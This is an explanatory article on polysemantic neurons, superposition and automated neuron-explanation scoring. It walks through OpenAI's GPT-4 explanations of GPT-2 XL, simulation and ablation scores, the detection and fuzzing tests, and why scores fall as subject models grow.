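# Polysemantic neurons and automated explanation scores as language models grow

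## What a neuron is and what it means to explain one

A neuron in a language model is a computing unit that outputs one number, its activation, for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that the model processes. Explaining a neuron means writing a short phrase, such as "medical text", that describes when its activation will be large. This is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained network. For years people wrote these explanations by hand, one neuron at a time.

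In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work of explaining neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they had GPT-4 write explanations for neurons in smaller models, and gave each one an explanation score based on how well it predicted the neuron's real activations. People most need to understand the large models, but The Decoder reported in *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* (2023) that the method worked less well as the models under study got larger.

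A model's outputs don't fully show what it learned in training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing concern at Anthropic that outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models solve more tasks without writing out the steps. If neurons were readable, auditors could look for problems there too, and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons already help an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models.

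### One token through one layer

GPT-style language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes each token separately. The neurons are in the MLP layers. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports that these layers also contain about two thirds of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

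What connects the blocks is the residual stream: for each token, one long list of numbers (a vector) that every layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the token's residual stream after block i, a(i) is what the attention layer added and m(i) is what the MLP layer added. The sum starts from the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up before any processing. A layer can cancel what is already in the stream only by adding its opposite. After the last block, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

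Now take the sentence "In Paris, the rain stopped" and follow the token "the" into an MLP layer. Attention has by then added some information about the tokens before it, including the comma. Suppose that the layer contains a neuron like one that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found, which fires (outputs a large number) almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. In GPT-2, OpenAI's model family of 2019, a neuron computes

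activation = GeLU(w_in · x + b)

The vector x is the residual stream after a normalizing step that puts it on a standard scale. The neuron's input weights, w_in, form a vector of the same length. The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when x points in roughly the direction of w_in. The bias b is a constant. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens negative ones to nearly zero. If the stream carries the information that a comma came just before, and the dot product plus b is 3, the activation is 2.996. If there was no comma and the total is −2, the activation is about −0.05.

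Each neuron also has a second vector, w_out, and the layer adds activation × w_out to the residual stream. Since w_out is fixed after training, the token changes only how much of it a plain neuron contributes. The MLP layer's total contribution, m(i), is the sum of these scaled vectors over all its neurons, plus a constant.

These numbers are more promising to study than the individual entries of the residual stream. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could apply a random linear transformation to a word embedding, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has completely different entries. No single entry can therefore mean much. Inside the MLP layer, such a transformation can't be undone in the same way, because GeLU acts on each neuron's number separately. Elhage and colleagues call the neurons' axes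 a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

### Gated neurons have two useful signs

Llama, Qwen, Mistral and many other current open models use a different neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the formula for the common version, SwiGLU. Leaving out bias terms, it is

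activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

The neuron now has two sets of reading weights and multiplies their results. Swish (also called SiLU) is the curve z / (1 + e^(−z)), which looks much like GeLU. Google's Gemma models use GeLU instead. The writing step is unchanged.

This change affects what a person has to look at. GeLU never drops below about −0.17, so a plain neuron can only add its output vector or contribute almost nothing. In a gated neuron, the second factor doesn't pass through an activation function, so it can be strongly negative. The gate roughly determines whether the neuron acts, and the second factor determines whether it adds or subtracts its output vector. If the gate sum is 4 and the other sum is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If the other sum is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the layer subtracts the output vector as strongly as it would have added it. With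 a gate sum of −4, both activations shrink to about 0.14 in size.

Gerstner and Schütze also note that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activations is therefore an accident of training, and someone who collects only the largest positive ones may be looking at the wrong sign. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where neuron 2,760 of layer 28 promotes the token "John" at negative activations, the only ones that occur with its gate open. Some researchers therefore now examine each sign separately and call it a neuron pole. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) gives estimates per pole rather than per neuron.

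### How many neurons there are

The MLP layers in an ordinary transformer usually have the same width, so the number of neurons is the number of layers times that width.

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18 | 2,048 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 6,400 | 307,200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 12,288 | 442,368 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 21,504 | 1,333,248 |

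GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and OpenAI published the explanations when it announced the work in 2023. The Qwen figure appears in the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue whose makers pushed each neuron of Qwen3-8B up and then down, 884,736 cases in all, and asked the model each time who it was.

The number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) notes that the neuron total grows 36-fold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, while the parameter count grows 100-fold. Qwen3-8B has more than five times the parameters of GPT-2 XL but only 1.4 times the neurons. Much of the extra size goes into longer weight vectors, which let each neuron read from and write to a wider residual stream.

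Some recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each block holds many small MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them. Each token therefore passes through only a small fraction of the neurons. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, the experts chosen for a token hold 4,096 neurons per layer.

### Reading a neuron

To explain a neuron, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and sort the passages by activation. They then read the top passages and name what they have in common.

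Some neurons are easy to explain. Besides the comma neuron, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues describe a neuron in GPT-2 that activates in medical contexts, such as abstracts from the PubMed database, but not in other kinds of text. Anyone who reads the passages that activate it most strongly can explain it in two words and then test that explanation on new passages.

The best-known neuron that lacks a single simple explanation is in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Zoom In* as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether cats and cars shared some subtle visual property, they looked at images optimized to make the neuron fire. They found the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Language models have neurons that look similar. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found neurons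 in early layers that fire on many unrelated word sequences. Geva and colleagues (2020) found 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum.

Top passages show a neuron only at its most active, and passages that activate it weakly can look different. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to sea voyages in general and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether that counts as one concept or several depends on how far down the list of passages the reader goes and how broadly the reader defines a concept. Researchers now dispute how mixed the supposedly mixed neurons are, and these same choices affect the answer.

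### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input, or a concept, that the network represents, whether or not any single neuron stands for it. Two possible examples are "this is Python code" and "the previous token contains a comma". Researchers acknowledge that this definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues consider three candidate definitions and do not firmly commit to any of them.

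A monosemantic neuron responds to one describable thing. A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated, as the cat-and-car neuron does. Two groups of passages can seem unrelated until someone notices what connects them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and prefer to sort neurons by the computations they take part in.

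In superposition, a model stores more features than it has neurons, or more than its residual stream has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones, so the overlaps can stay small. They still cause interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others appear to be faintly present too. If most features are absent from most tokens, they seldom interfere with one another, and the benefit of the extra capacity can outweigh the noise. Elhage and colleagues showed that small artificial networks learn to store features this way.

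Superposition is a theory of why neurons are polysemantic, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A reader calls a neuron polysemantic when the passages that activate it most seem to involve several unrelated things. Superposition would produce such neurons, but a neuron might also look polysemantic because the reader missed what its passages have in common.

### Why would the scores fall?

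Superposition suggests one possible reason for lower scores in larger models, which may pack more concepts into each neuron. Some crowding is at least plausible because larger models learn more about the world, and their neuron counts grow more slowly than their parameter counts. A short phrase would then cover less of what a neuron responds to, so even the best available phrase would score lower.

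Alternatively, each neuron may still have one function, but one that is harder to describe. Bills and colleagues found a "pattern break" neuron, which fires where text breaks from the pattern it had been following. The passages that activate it most need not share a word or topic. If neurons like this make up a larger share of larger models, explanations will get worse even without an increase in polysemanticity.

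The remaining possibility is that the method is at fault. GPT-4 may have seen too few passages or the wrong ones, or its explanations may have been too vague to predict the neuron's activity. The OpenAI team noticed that the explanations tended to be too broad. If the method is at fault, a falling score reflects the limits of a 2023 explainer more than the neurons themselves.

Shone and Dunlap list poorly fitting automated explanations among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons. Many turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active units from a much larger set. That move was probably necessary if packing caused the fall in scores, but if the method caused it, researchers may have given up on neurons too early.

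The candidates lead to different predictions. A neuron packed with many features should need a list of separate phrases, while an abstract one should need a single better phrase. If the method was at fault, a stronger explainer should raise the scores for the same neurons, with the largest gains in the larger models. Abstraction and a weak method are hard to distinguish, though, because both would explain why a newer model can name a concept today that GPT-4 could not name in 2023.

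## How an automated explanation score is computed

OpenAI's scoring method gives language models three roles. The subject model contains the neuron. The explainer writes a short phrase describing the neuron, based on examples of its activity. The simulator uses only that phrase to predict the neuron's activations on new text. In the main 2023 experiments, the subject model was GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders came up with the simulation test.

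### Writing the explanation

OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, picked the five with the highest single-token activations, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives the figures as 50,000 excerpts and 20 picked per neuron. OpenAI used the top excerpts because GPT-4 wrote better explanations from them than from random ones.

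The explainer, GPT-4, receives each excerpt as a list of tokens, with a tab and an activation after every token. The prompt also includes a few other neurons with good explanations as examples. The activations make the prompt long, about 2,300 tokens per neuron by Lee and colleagues' count. GPT-4 replies with a short phrase. OpenAI was able to raise the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, checking how the neuron responded to them, and having GPT-4 revise the phrase.

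### Simulating the neuron

The simulator receives the explanation and some excerpts that were not among the explainer's five examples, without their activations. If those five examples were reused, the explainer could score well by listing the words in them.

For each token, the simulator has to say how active the neuron would be on a scale from 0 to 10. A language model doesn't produce a single number directly. It produces a probability for every possible next token, including the tokens "0", "1" and so on up to "10". The predicted activation s is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

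s = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

If the simulator gives 6 a probability of 30%, 7 a probability of 40% and 8 a probability of 30%, the predicted activation is 1.8 + 2.8 + 2.4 = 7. If it gives 0 a probability of 60% and 10 a probability of 40%, the prediction is 4. Using the most likely number instead would give 0 and ignore the 40% probability of 10.

Asking for one token at a time is slow, so OpenAI also designed a prompt with a placeholder after every token, which lets the researcher read all the probabilities in one pass. This works only if the researcher can see the model's probabilities. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* that most proprietary models don't expose them. Lee and colleagues had to use a GPT-3.5 model as their simulator because they couldn't access GPT-4's probabilities.

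### The correlation score

There are now two numbers for every token, the real activation a and the simulated activation s. The score is the Pearson correlation between them:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here ā and s̄ are the averages, and each sum runs over all the tokens in the scoring excerpts. The numerator is large if the simulated and real activations are above their averages at the same tokens. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1.

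Choi and colleagues use the example phrase "Submissions are due September 1st", which their model splits into eight tokens. The explanation is that the neuron fires on due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications. In the invented numbers below, the neuron's own activations average 2 and the simulated activations average 3.

| Token | Real (a) | Simulated (s) | a − ā | s − s̄ | Product |
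|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| missions | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 6 |
| due | 10 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| September | 2 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (space) | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| st | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

The products add up to 48. The squared deviations add up to 80 for the real activations and 60 for the simulated ones, so the score is 48 / √(80 × 60), or about 0.69. Almost all of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from the token "September". The simulator predicted 8 for it, treating the month as part of "deadlines", but this neuron fires mainly on "due". If the simulator had predicted 2, the score would have been 0.96.

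A correlation of 0.7 means that an explanation accounts for about half, not 70%, of the variance, which is the spread of the real activations around their average. The share of variance explained is the square of the score, and 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. In the example, the straight line that best converts a simulated activation, s, into a real one is 0.8 × s − 0.4. Without any explanation, the best guess for every token is the average, 2, and the squared errors add up to 80. With the line, they add up to 41.6, a reduction of 38.4, or 48%, which is the square of the example's score.

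Squaring a score gives the share of variance explained, which reduces low scores proportionally more than high ones. Lee and colleagues treated GPT-2 XL neurons with scores above 0.35 as interpretable, and 0.35 corresponds to 12% of the variance. OpenAI considered an explanation with a score of 0.8 to cover most of a neuron's top-activating behavior, and 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

The correlation also wouldn't change if the simulator doubled all its predictions or added 1 to each. This is useful because an explanation such as "deadlines" doesn't indicate whether the neuron's real activations peak at 3 or at 30. Researchers still use this measure for neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating models for explaining polysemantic neurons, defines its score as the same correlation on held-out text.

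### Which text to score on

Scoring an explanation on random text tests it on what the model normally processes, but many neurons rarely fire on such text. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, it has about a 6% chance of firing at least once in ten random excerpts of 64 tokens (640 tokens in total). In the other 94% of cases, the score depends on how well the simulator predicts small fluctuations around zero, which the explanation was not meant to cover.

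OpenAI therefore also reported top-and-random scores, for which it mixed excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht give another reason for this choice, which is that a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers all of its activity. Strongly activating excerpts let researchers test the method as if that problem had already been solved. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the mixture as a way to reduce variance without scoring the hundreds of excerpts per neuron that a reliable score on random text would need.

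The mixture is biased toward explanations that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" correctly predicts high activations in all the top excerpts. It is wrong on ordinary sentences about bus stops, but the scoring sample may not contain any.

As a rough example, suppose again that the neuron fires on one token in 10,000, and that a broad explanation predicts activity on those tokens and on an equal number of wrong ones. If activity is simply on or off, the correlation over a very large body of text is about 0.71. A sample of five top and five random excerpts again has about a 6% chance of containing any of the wrong tokens, so the same explanation will usually get a perfect score of 1 on the sample.

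Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe the bias in terms of recall and precision. Recall is the share of the neuron's activity that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of the explanation's predictions that are correct. For a neuron that fires on pets, the explanations "pets" and "animals" both have perfect recall, but "animals" has lower precision. Scores on top excerpts mostly measure recall. In their tests, plain correlation could distinguish correct explanations from overly broad ones, while correlation on top-and-random text often couldn't. They think this is why some of GPT-4's explanations with very high scores did much worse when an audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), also counted false alarms.

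The score also depends on the ratio of top to random inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues used equal numbers of each. Choi and colleagues use 20 top excerpts and only five random ones, which they include to penalize broad descriptions. Five random excerpts can show that an explanation like "nouns" is too broad, but they will seldom show this for "the word 'stop'", because the word rarely appears in so small a sample.

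### Scoring by ablation

Correlation treats an activation as something to predict, whether or not it changes what the model does. Ablation scoring checks the effect on the model's output. In general, ablation means switching a component off to see what changes. Here researchers replace the neuron's activation with another value, and they need three runs of the subject model on the same text:

1. They run the model normally and record the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens.
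2. They run it again, replacing the neuron's activation at each token with the simulator's prediction.
3. They run it once more, replacing the activation at every token with the neuron's average.

They then measure how far the outputs of each altered run are from the normal ones. OpenAI used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero if they are identical, and averaged it over all tokens. The score is

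ablation score = 1 − (divergence with simulated activations) / (divergence with the average activation)

A perfect simulation leaves the outputs unchanged and scores 1. A simulation that does no better than the neuron's average activation scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Unlike correlation, this test depends on scale, so a simulated activation must be converted to the neuron's own units before it is used in the subject model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) explains that the conversion is a straight line, c × s + d, where s is the simulated activation, and that OpenAI calculated c and d from the correlation between simulated and real activations. With the line from the worked example, a simulated 7 becomes 5.2.

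Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute because each explanation needs its own run of the subject model. OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable substitute and mostly used that. The two scores aren't on the same scale, though. Oikarinen and Weng applied both to an image classifier, with a slightly different measure of the change in output, and found that the ablation score rose roughly with the square of the correlation. Their best explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 and an average ablation score of 0.07.

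### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues developed tests that require less compute for the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that many researchers turned to after studying neurons. A feature of this kind is inactive on almost every token, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is on or off. The tests therefore measure how well an explanation separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

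In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a set of short excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In their comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature. They drew the activating excerpts evenly from ten levels of activation, so an explanation that fits only the strongest activations scores lower.

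The deadline neuron shows how the two tests differ. Given the explanation "deadlines", a model can pick out "Submissions are due September 1st" from a set of unrelated sentences, so the explanation does well in detection. It does worse in fuzzing, because the model can't tell from it that a mark on "due" is right and a mark on "September" is wrong. The explanation "the word 'due'" will do well in fuzzing, but in detection it will lead the model to accept "due to rain" if the researcher includes such a sentence among the non-activating excerpts. Paulo and colleagues say that how to choose these excerpts needs more work.

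Of the tests used by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing agrees best with simulation, since both mostly check whether the explanation leads to the right tokens. Fuzzing also came closest to human ratings of how well explanations fitted particular excerpts, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation costs about $3,600 if all the probabilities come from one pass and $18,700 if it runs token by token.

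### Trained explainers and simulators

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce kept the simulation test but trained models specially for it. They wanted to explain all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate explanations for positive and negative activations, so prompting a large model for every candidate explanation would have cost too much.

Choi and colleagues' explainer receives 10 to 20 top excerpts with the most active tokens in double braces, instead of a number after every token. It writes many candidate explanations, and the simulator scores them all so that the researchers can keep the best. Scores for the same neuron can vary widely. For one neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "stab", a candidate about official documentation scored 0.01, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one that listed the fragments scored 0.86. The researchers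 then took the best of 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons and trained GPT-4o-mini to write explanations like them. The trained explainer wrote 25 candidates for every neuron in the model, and the researchers published the best one in their database.

The simulator is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to read an explanation and a passage and output an activation from 0 to 10 at each token. Its training data would ideally have paired accurate explanations with real activations, but producing accurate explanations was the goal of the work. The training therefore had two stages. The first used randomly chosen candidate explanations and produced a rough simulator. The second used that simulator to pick better candidates, then trained the final simulator on them.

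This design favors explanations that this particular simulator can use. That usually helps, because a trained simulator has learned how neurons tend to behave, for example that a neuron for deadlines may fire on "due" and not on the date. But Choi and colleagues warn that it could also learn links between wordings and activations that no person would recognize, and so give high scores to explanations that are less useful to people. Oikarinen and Weng raise a similar concern about using one model as both explainer and simulator, as OpenAI did, because the same error could affect both steps. OpenAI checked for this by asking people to compare explanations, and the people preferred the higher-scoring ones.

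### Why scores from different methods don't compare

A score of 0.7 means different things in detection and simulation. Researchers often report detection and fuzzing scores as the area under a curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random activating example above a random non-activating one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, but it gives 0 on the correlation scale used for simulation.

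| Method | What the scorer predicts | Score for guessing | What does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random text | An activation for each token | 0 | Matching all of the neuron's activity, including weak activations |
| Simulation, top and random text | An activation for each token | 0 | Covering the strongest activations |
| Ablation | An activation for each token | 0 or below | Preserving the model's output |
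| Detection | Yes or no for each excerpt | 0.5 | Naming the right kind of text |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are right | 0.5 | Naming the right tokens |

Even for simulation scores, zero is too simple a baseline. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced a new type of sparse autoencoder, also tested an untrained one with random weights. Explanations of its features scored much lower than explanations of trained autoencoders' features, but their average was still clearly above zero. A low positive score may therefore provide little information about the model without such a baseline for comparison.

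Scores computed with the same formula aren't necessarily comparable, because they also depend on the simulator. Choi and colleagues scored the same explanations of 100 neurons with two simulators. The average correlation was 0.61 with the simulator they had trained and 0.38 with a much larger Llama model that they had only prompted, using OpenAI's method. Squaring these averages gives about 37% of variance explained for the first simulator and 14% for the second.

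### What a single score mixes together

A neuron may score low because it responds to unrelated things or because its explanation had to be short. OpenAI asked for short explanations and acknowledged that some neurons may be too complex to describe briefly. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores don't account for the length of explanations, so a method that allows long lists has an advantage over one that limits them to a few words.

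The explainer affects the score too. Lee and colleagues kept the simulator fixed and changed only how the prompt presented the excerpts. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, while with GPT-4 it hardly changed. The gain came from GPT-3.5, the weaker model, processing plain text more easily, not from any difference in the neurons.

An individual score may depend most on which examples happen to be drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored several hundred sparse autoencoder features in two language models while varying the text source, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores. The features that scored highest with one draw were no more likely than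 chance to score highest with another. Rewording the explanation mattered much less. The study covered autoencoder features at one layer of each model and used the same scorer throughout, so the 59% may not hold for neurons. But any method that scores a neuron on a handful of excerpts has the same problem.

Average scores are much steadier than individual ones. In the same experiments, the mean simulation score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four sources of text, even though scores for individual features varied widely. The exact score of one neuron in a database therefore deserves little weight, though an average over thousands of neurons can be reliable if the method stays the same. OpenAI's comparison of model sizes uses such averages, so random variation should mostly cancel out, but a bias that grows with the size of the subject model would not. If neurons in larger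 models need longer explanations, or if it takes more than five excerpts to show what they do, a fixed procedure will give them lower scores on average no matter how many neurons it covers.

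## What was found when larger models were explained

Most of GPT-4's explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored poorly. The average score was about 0.15, according to *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to Explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University. An explanation with that score accounts for about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations.

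### How well GPT-4 explained GPT-2 XL

For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7% of the total, GPT-4's explanation captured more than half of the variance, which requires a score above about 0.71. OpenAI found that more than 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Without the 5,203 best-explained neurons, the average score would still be about 0.14, so low scores were typical.

The Taiwanese slides include two of GPT-4's explanations with their scores. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly", which scored 0.42. It described another as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", which scored 0.14. People who studied that second neuron found that it fires after a typo. A neuron with a near-average score can therefore respond to one simple pattern that GPT-4's explanation misses.

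When the OpenAI team looked through neurons themselves, the typical one "appeared quite polysemantic", according to *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining Large Language Models"), a set of Chinese notes on the paper. This was an impression rather than a measurement.

Even the best explanations were incomplete. In the same notes, explanations with a correlation score of 0.9 had an average ablation score of 0.6 on the mixture of top and random excerpts, and 0.3 on random excerpts alone. At 0.3, replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones disturbs the model's outputs 70% as much as replacing them with the neuron's average. OpenAI also considered most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to understand many of the interesting ones.

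A rule that doesn't use the explanation at all can beat a score of 0.15. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested such a rule on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, for which GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. The rule predicts 1 for every token in a neuron's five top excerpts, which OpenAI's files list first, and 0 for every other token. It averaged 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

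GPT-4 wasn't given the information about which excerpts were the top ones, so the comparison was unfair. But the result shows how high a method can score just by telling strongly activating excerpts from random ones, without identifying which tokens matter. GPT-4's explanations did contain information about the neurons. Chen gave them to a different simulator, a commercial model called Jev, which scored 0.197 with the correct explanations and 0.017 when they were shuffled among the neurons.

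### Scores fell as the subject model grew

OpenAI ran separate experiments on the size of the explainer, the simulator and the subject model. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, larger explainers improved the scores slowly, and larger simulators were better at their task, though none matched people. With larger subject models, they write, the scores "plummet". Neither their summary nor OpenAI's announcement gives the size of the drop or specifies whether it appeared on random text, on the mixture with top excerpts, or on both. The two sources therefore support the claim that scores fall as subject models grow, but not an estimate of how quickly neurons become harder to explain.

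OpenAI's announcement tentatively attributes the drop to later layers being harder to explain. This is an interpretation, but it has some support because scores within a model also fell with depth. Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar pattern from SASC, a different method in which a language model summarizes the short phrases that most activate a unit. When researchers applied SASC to features of BERT, an older Google language model, the scores got worse in later layers. Those features were combinations of many neurons, so the pattern may not be specific to individual neurons.

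An invented example shows how depth alone could produce the whole effect. Suppose a layer's average score is 0.30 minus 0.005 for every layer of depth. A model with 12 layers then averages 0.27, and one with 48 layers averages 0.18. Layer 5 scores the same in both models. The larger model averages lower only because its 36 additional layers are all harder to explain than any layer in the smaller one.

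Greater depth can explain the drop in scores only if the difficulty of explaining a neuron depends on the number of layers before it. Difficulty might instead depend on how far through the model the neuron is, so that layer 6 of 12 is as hard as layer 24 of 48. Both models would then have the same average score, and depth couldn't explain the drop. Comparing the same layer number in models of different sizes can distinguish these possibilities. If layer 5 scores lower in the larger model, something other than the extra layers is making its neurons harder to explain.

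Even if depth accounts for the drop, that doesn't explain why later layers score lower. Their neurons may respond to more unrelated features or to more abstract ones. The method may also work poorly on them because it explains a neuron only by the text that activates it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It could make the model capitalize the next word or keep count of sentences, and "fires on periods" would describe both equally well. A neuron that mainly influences the next word may have no simple description based on the preceding words. Such a neuron would score low even if it did only one thing.

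### What else changed the scores

People explained GPT-2 neurons only slightly better than GPT-4 did. *用 AI 來解釋 AI* gives an average score of 0.18 for human explanations and 0.15 for GPT-4's. GPT-4's skill as an explainer is therefore unlikely to have been the only problem. If it had been, the human explanations should have scored much higher. Their low scores don't show that the neurons lacked good short explanations, because a simulator still had to turn the human explanations into activations, and according to the slides, a weak simulator will give even a precise explanation a low score.

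Revising the explanations also helped, and here the fault was clearly in the method. In one example from the slides, the first explanation, based on the top excerpts, was that a neuron responded to the word "all". New sentences containing "all" did not activate it, and the revised explanation was "not all". The neuron had a single function throughout, and the first explanation was too broad.

OpenAI also looked for directions that would be easier to explain than neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and its activation on a token is

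d = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the neurons' activations and v₁, v₂ and so on are fixed weights. A single neuron is the case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search starts with random weights and repeats two steps:

1. The explainer describes the direction, and the simulator predicts its activations from the description.
2. An optimizer keeps the predictions fixed and adjusts the weights so that the direction's real activations correlate better with them.

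In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The explanations accounted for 52% of the variance for a typical direction and 2% for a typical neuron. The directions also scored better than about 98.5% of the neurons that OpenAI had explained.

One would expect this gap if the layer represents describable concepts spread over many neurons, as in superposition. It also means that the simulator could produce high scores when it had a suitable target. But the comparison favors the directions, because they were optimized to score well and the neurons weren't. Once the predictions are fixed, finding the best weights amounts to a linear regression with thousands of neurons as inputs, and the search can settle on whatever concepts are easiest to describe. The experiment also covers only one layer, so it can't show whether neurons in larger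 models hold more concepts than those in smaller models.

OpenAI reported that changing the subject model's activation function also improved the scores. One function it tried was sparse, meaning it leaves fewer neurons active at a time. The improvement is evidence that the neurons affect the scores, because an explainer of the same quality does better on some kinds of neurons than on others.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) took this idea much further in a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In each MLP layer, they kept only the eight largest activations at every token and set the others to zero. They then had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 neurons and tested the descriptions by detection. Detection accuracy was 87%, compared with 67% for an ordinary model of the same width and 50% for guessing. The sparse model predicted text about as accurately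 as an ordinary model with one eighth as many neurons, so it needed extra width to make up for its restriction.

### What changed along with size

OpenAI's method stayed the same across model sizes, but the models differed in several ways. Larger models have more layers and more neurons in each layer, and they may also differ in how thoroughly they have learned from their training data. *大语言模型的解释* lists training time among the factors that may affect explanation scores, and OpenAI ran a separate experiment on it. Comparing models of different sizes therefore isolates the effect of size only if the models have had comparable training.

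GPT-4 was the explainer for every subject model, so its advantage over the subject shrank as the subject grew. By the figures Atkinson and Feucht use, GPT-4 had more than 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. If a larger subject model has learned subtler distinctions, GPT-4 is more likely to miss them.

A fixed amount of text could also represent neurons less well in larger models, if those models have more neurons that fire rarely. The 60,000 excerpts that OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL contain 3.84 million tokens. A neuron that fires once in every million tokens would fire about four times in that sample, too few to fill the explainer's five top excerpts.

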